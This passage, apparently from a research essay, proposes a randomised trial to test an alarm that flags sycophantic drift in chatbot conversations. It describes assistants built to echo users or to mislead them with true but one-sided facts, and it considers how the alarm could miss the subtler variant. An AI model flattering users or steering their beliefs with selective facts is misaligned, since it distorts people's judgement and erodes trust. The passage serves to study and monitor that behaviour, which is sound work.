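Because drifting conversations are rare, it is also hard to measure how many the alarm misses. If 1 per cent of conversations drift, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten drifting ones. If the alarm caught nine of them, its true catch rate could be from about 55 per cent to nearly 100. Labelling more of the flagged conversations wouldn't help, because the missed ones are among those the alarm didn't flag, where only about one in 940 is drifting.

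### A trial that creates drift

A randomised trial gets round this problem by producing drift on purpose. The following design is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative.

Participants would talk to either an impartial or a sycophantic assistant, both built on the same model. Half of the sycophantic assistants would echo the user's conclusions, and the other half would support those conclusions with true but one-sided facts. Every assistant would come in a warm and a plain style. Naveed and Fain didn't vary style separately, so they couldn't tell whether people disliked the accurate version for disagreeing or for how it disagreed.

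The questions need answers that the researchers know but participants can't look up during the session. They could come from case files on damp houses where a surveyor later found the cause of the damp. The number-rule task would be enough for a pilot.

Test conversations would have to be longer than those in most experiments. Naveed and Fain's participants averaged 3.4 exchanges per topic, with a maximum of seven. Even constant echoes set off the alarm only at turn 8, so it would never have gone off in their study. Twenty turns would give drift time to develop.

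Participants would give a probability for each possible answer before and after the conversation. Measuring confidence alone isn't enough. Naveed and Fain found that confidence fell in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the accurate version and 3.6 per cent with the default one. Their topics, such as the four-day week, had no agreed answer, so nobody can tell whether those people had become better calibrated or merely discouraged.

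When the correct answer is known, researchers can measure accuracy and confidence in one score by squaring the difference between a participant's stated probability and the truth, which is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. If a participant's belief in a false diagnosis rises from 60 to 90 per cent, the squared error rises from 0.36 to 0.81. If the belief instead falls to 30 per cent, the error falls to 0.09. Researchers could define a harmful conversation as one that raises a participant's error by at least 0.1.

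The trial would need about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between them. Afterwards, the researchers should tell all the participants the right answer and explain what the assistant was doing.

#### Emotional support as a separate group

Some participants would bring a personal problem instead of a factual question. This part could follow a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, who asked roughly 400 adults to describe a situation they wanted advice on, then randomly assigned them to an open-ended conversation with a sycophantic or neutral AI. Afterwards, the adults rated how much emotional support, esteem, information and certainty they had received.

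In the trial, labellers who couldn't see the alarm's output would also judge whether the assistant had endorsed a doubtful belief or plan, or had only acknowledged feelings. The ratings alone wouldn't be enough, for the same reasons that rule out preference votes elsewhere. Researchers could ask participants some weeks later whether they had acted on the conversation and regretted it.

The researchers should report the false positive rate for emotional support conversations separately, because the overall rate can hide it. Suppose 800 of 9,900 good conversations are emotional support, and the alarm flags 40 per cent of those but only 1.9 per cent of the rest. The overall rate is still 5 per cent, but nearly two-thirds of the false alarms interrupt emotional support conversations.

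#### Thresholds and baselines

The researchers would choose all the settings on one set of conversations, publish them, and then test the alarm on new participants, new questions and at least one other model. Otherwise they could keep adjusting the settings until the alarm appeared to work by chance. If they tried 20 useless, unrelated rules, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one would pass a test at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

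The researchers should compare the alarm with simpler rules, such as flagging long replies, late turns, high agreement alone or low new content alone. For a fair comparison, they would set every rule to flag the same share of harmless conversations, say 5 per cent, and count how many harmful ones each catches. Because the combined alarm raises fewer false alarms than agreement alone, it can use looser thresholds and still flag the same share of harmless conversations. Any advantage would come from the extra harmful conversations those looser thresholds catch.

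Researchers should also make the comparison within each type of assistant. An alarm that only detected the sycophantic assistant's style would seem to predict harm across the whole trial, even if it couldn't identify which of that assistant's users had been misled.

The share of correct alarms in the trial wouldn't carry over to ordinary use. If half the trial conversations drifted by design, 95 per cent of alarms would be correct at the error rates in the table above. Operators would have to recalculate that share using the trial's catch rate and false positive rate, and the base rate of drift in their own conversations.

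The alarm should run silently during this trial, since a warning or correction would change the conversation the researchers are measuring. A second trial would randomise the response to an alarm to test whether acting on it helps. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its influence on them, so even a perfectly accurate alarm could fail if it only displayed a warning.

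### Results that would sink the proposal

If agreement alone caught as many harmful conversations at the same false positive rate as the two signals combined, tracking new content wouldn't be worth the extra work. The researchers should decide in advance how large an advantage would justify that work, for example catching 10 percentage points more of the harmful conversations. It would be a worse result if reply length or turn number did as well, because the alarm would probably just be a complicated way of detecting that a conversation had gone on for a long time.

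The alarm would also fail if flagged participants' beliefs were at least as accurate as those of similar participants whose conversations it didn't flag. It might still match people's labels closely, but it would be detecting a style of conversation that doesn't measurably harm the accuracy of users' beliefs.

If the alarm has a high false positive rate in the emotional-support group, no version of it should interrupt users, however well it performs on factual questions. It might still be usable as a check that runs in the background.

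The most damaging result would be if the sycophantic assistant that gives one-sided facts misled participants more than the one that echoes them, but the alarm went off mainly for the echoing one. An operator who used the alarm to choose between the two would then pick the more harmful assistant.
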